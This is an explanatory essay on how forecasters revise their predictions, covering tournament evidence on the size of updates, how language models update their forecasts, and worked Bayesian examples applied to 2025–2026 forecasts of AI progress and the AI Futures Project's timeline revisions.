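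People may give too little weight to their own earlier forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin show that such a forecaster reacts too strongly to each piece of news and, in the long run, is less certain than she should be, because she keeps discarding part of what she learned. Her forecasts would show excess movement, and the last one would often be too close to 50%. The card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people may instead overreact to a stream of weak news while a question is open and underreact to strong news near the end. Nobody has tested which of these explains the tournament results. In either case, a forecaster who made all her updates smaller would reduce the swings but end up even further from the right answer.

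### Where the pattern weakens

The evidence for small steps comes mostly from questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, as when a leader could have fallen before a deadline but didn't. These made up 73% of the tournament's questions. On them, steps one standard deviation larger were associated with scores 0.087 standard deviations worse. On the other questions, scores were 0.028 standard deviations worse, and the association was not statistically significant. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of the other questions, compared with 482 for the status-quo questions. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, but it is no particular reason to expect an estimate a third of the size. The association between update frequency and scores was about as strong on both sets of questions.

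Atanasov and colleagues say that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. That seems too confident for their results on the size of updates. A forecaster who starts at 5% on every question about whether a government will fall, and gradually lowers her forecast to 1%, makes tiny updates and scores very well as long as governments survive. When one is about to fall, she needs to make a large update, and her habit of small steps is little evidence of whether she will. Some of the apparent skill of forecasters who update in small steps may be a correct expectation that most events won't happen before the deadline.

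Update frequency mattered less among the best forecasters. In a separate analysis of 175 superforecasters, small steps were as closely associated with accuracy as in the main sample. The association for frequency was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance, although frequent updating was still associated with more accurate final forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues think that extra updates may help less and less, and might eventually do harm. Someone who updates once in three months has probably missed something important, while someone who already updates every few weeks is at more risk of reacting to irrelevant news.

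They also doubt that the findings apply where large shifts are much more common. In sport, one event can change the course of a game, and in drug development, the public gets a few very informative trial results. Their tournament included some turbulent subjects, such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, but much of the information reached forecasters as gradual changes in public mood or economic data.

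### Do language models revise forecasts as human crowds do?

In the most direct comparison so far, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually failed to update their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduced EvolveCast, a test that pairs 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and compares how the models and the Metaculus crowd change their forecasts after each item. The best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time, and the paper describes the models' updates as too conservative. But it tested only small models and, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) points out, did not directly compare the size of their updates with the crowd's. Jhang tested newer models on everyday inferences, and all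 15 set-ups moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points, though the data could not show whether they moved the right distance. Results also differ by task. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that models reasoning about forecasting questions tended to move further towards whichever answer they already favoured. In contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that five frontier models choosing laboratory experiments overreacted to new data, even after a correction for measurement noise. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to imitate how 391 people changed their opinions after reading online comments, and the models changed position more often than the people did, but by less. *Belief-State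 Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts by AI agents that search for evidence generally became more accurate between the first and last versions, although some frontier agents also changed their probabilities without enough evidence.

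## How should a forecast change after a new AI result?

Most people who forecast AI progress for 2025 and 2026 underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

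### The record

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and includes his own misses:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
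| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an open maths problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. LEAP's experts were closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg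 and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That is about 6% a year if the chance was constant.

These misses have much the same cause, faster improvement in AI models than expected, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Those respondents expected a higher score than Todd expected a year later. But their median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

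### Low first forecasts and small revisions

Most of the forecasts that Todd scored are single numbers, so they can't show whether people started too low or failed to revise.

LEAP asked its panellists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, which gives some direct evidence on how forecasters revise. On its ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, which is consistent with correcting a low first forecast, but nobody can yet say whether they moved far enough. Individual revisions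 went in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than a point and 11% going down by more than a point.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are a clearer sign of underreaction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% success. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Todd had forecast six. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

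The panel's medians match an old trend. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares the original trend, in which horizons double every 7 months, with a newer one in which they double every 3.5 months. From 1.5 hours in late April, the old trend reaches about 3.5 hours by the end of December and the new one about 8. The median expert also gave only a 50% chance that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030, although the old trend would reach that length in autumn 2027. Some panellists may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. Still, the faster trend was two years old by the time of the survey, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published four days before the survey opened, had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

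Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, instead started with a low forecast and quickly corrected it. On 14 January, she made predictions about software engineering for 2026. By the following month, she considered them much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### Working through a new result

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between it and the older one. Halfway is a reasonable starting point if the two trends seem equally likely, but leaving the forecast there after new evidence supports the faster trend is underreaction.

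Suppose a forecaster gives each trend a 50% chance. She thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some deadline if the fast trend holds and a 10% chance if the slow one does, so her forecast is 35%. Before any results come in, she writes down what she expects to see under each trend, which makes it harder to believe afterwards that she had expected the result all along. A new model then gets a score that she had judged three times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one. By Bayes' rule, her odds on the fast trend rise from 1:1 to 3:1. A second, independent result of the same strength raises them to 9:1.

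| Evidence so far | Weight on fast trend | Forecast for the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% |
| One result | 75% | 47.5% |
| Two independent results | 90% | 55% |
| Two results from one release, the second adding nothing | 75% | 47.5% |

The last row matters because companies announce a new model with a dozen benchmark scores at once. If the model is unusually good, most of the scores will be high, and the forecaster should count them as roughly one result. The second score usually adds a little evidence. If, once she knows the first score, the second is 1.2 times as likely under the fast trend, her forecast rises to about 49%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd is similarly cautious about Mythos, which might show an acceleration but is a single data point and might reflect a one-off jump in training compute.

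This forecaster can't go above 60%, however many results favour the fast trend, because 60% is her forecast if the fast trend is certain. If 80% seems right to her, she needs a third hypothesis, such as progress that keeps accelerating.

She also has to judge benchmark gains on the right scale. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score of 90% can't double, so near the top of a test it is better to compare the odds of a correct answer. Those odds roughly double when a score rises from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 20% or from 90% to 95%. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, implied about six doublings of the odds in roughly four years. The actual score went from 40% to 94% in nine months, about four and a half doublings.

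The last step is to judge how much the trend affects the chance of reaching the milestone. Todd wrongly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas, but such a gap may exist for other milestones. If the forecaster thinks her milestone has only a 30% chance even on the fast trend, because it depends on messy work that benchmarks don't measure, the same two independent results raise her forecast from 20% to 28% instead of from 35% to 55%.

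The procedure also works when an expected result fails to appear. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress its author had thought plausible. Later results pointed toward faster progress, but that does not make the earlier revision a mistake.

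### One group's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow its updates. It uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
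- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives earlier dates for the Automated Coder than its authors had previously forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how fast METR's time horizons double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He therefore updated both his estimate of the trend and his view of how far it must continue to reach the milestone.

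In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Their medians for the same milestone were now November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They had added two new methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates.

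Kokotajlo took care not to give too much weight to one model. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speed-up in coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The part above 1 had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey included Mythos, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

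Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland must have changed his forecast more, since in August he had not expected even an Automated Coder, presumably the easier milestone, until 2030. The group also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

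### Was the November revision an overreaction?

The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Progress had already sped up by early 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

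Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a larger speed-up in research labour. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, AI would have to multiply the labour by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the speed-up may now be around ten times, because better methods get harder to find.

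Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Evidence ten times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't would raise a 4% probability only to 29%. But a forecaster should not trust a model completely. Suppose Kokotajlo had been 80% confident in his model and had given a 20% chance that it was badly wrong, in which case he would have put the chance of such an acceleration at 30%. His overall starting probability would have been about 9%, and the same evidence would have raised it to 50%. Lifland and colleagues did look for what was wrong with their model.

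A single figure of 1.9 greatly understates the uncertainty in the evidence. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the estimate is 1.4 and AI is still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would account for about a 1.3-fold acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

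Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid 2027 and mid 2028. This offers some reassurance, but several of the extrapolations rely on data from Anthropic, as METR's assessment does. Cotra's article also discusses METR's assessment, so someone who reads all three has seen roughly one piece of evidence. The evidence bore directly on how fast AI is automating AI research, so a large revision was justified, but moving everyone's forecast to 2027 is harder to justify from METR's figures alone.

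An experiment in Cade Massey and George Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) suggests when people are likely to get such judgements wrong. Participants watched a sequence of coloured balls and estimated the probability that the process producing them had switched from one mix of colours to another. The researchers varied how likely a switch was and how clearly the balls revealed it. People underreacted when switches were common and the signals were clear, and overreacted when switches were rare and the signals were noisy. Massey and Wu's explanation is that people focus on the signal and give too little weight to the system that produces it. For example, a signal that is three times as likely after a switch should raise a 2% probability of a switch to about 6%, but a 20% probability to about 43%. Someone who answers 20% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

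AI forecasters risk both underreaction and overreaction. LEAP's panellists gave forecasts that matched the old trend in time horizons after two years of a faster one, which looks like underreaction to a clear signal in a changing field. METR's estimate is a noisy signal of something the AI Futures Project had thought very unlikely, so overreaction is the greater danger there. The comparison with Massey and Wu's work is only an analogy, because they told their participants how likely a switch was, and nobody can tell AI forecasters that.

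Habitually making small updates offers little protection in either case. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, small updates were associated with accuracy mainly on questions where the status quo held, and many questions about AI are about when the status quo will end.

### Why median dates are hard to judge

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also made a large revision in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

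Erdil gave about a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gave 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or odds of about 0.5 to 1.9. The comparison is rough because the deadlines and definitions differ, but evidence with a likelihood ratio somewhere between 2 and 7 would be enough to move someone from Erdil's probability to the project's, even though their views seem very far apart.

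Median dates can exaggerate a change of mind in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance that a milestone arrives in 2027 and a 49% chance that it arrives in 2050, so her median is 2027. If a minor piece of bad news leads her to move two percentage points from the first date to the second, her median jumps 23 years to 2050, even though her probabilities have barely changed.

Outsiders can't test a series of forecast dates for overreaction the way they can test a series of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be likely for some rational forecaster. An estimate that keeps swinging between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the outcome had to be 0 or 1, but it could be normal if the outcome might be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. For a rational forecaster's expected values, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance,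 so testing for overreaction requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Outsiders can calculate that uncertainty from the probability of a yes-or-no event, but not from an average date. Median dates are probably even harder to test, because the expected change in a rational forecaster's median doesn't have to be zero.

In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Because Lifland's range was much wider, moving the median by a year would be a large change for Kokotajlo but a small one for Lifland.

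Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to check. Suppose someone raised her probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028 from 20% to 60% after METR's assessment. Her movement, the square of that change, would be 0.16, which is as much as she should have expected in total before the question resolved. Even so, a rational forecaster at 20% has up to a one-in-three chance of reaching 60% at some point, so one such jump is weak evidence of overreaction. Similar jumps by several people after the same assessment would be little more evidence than one.
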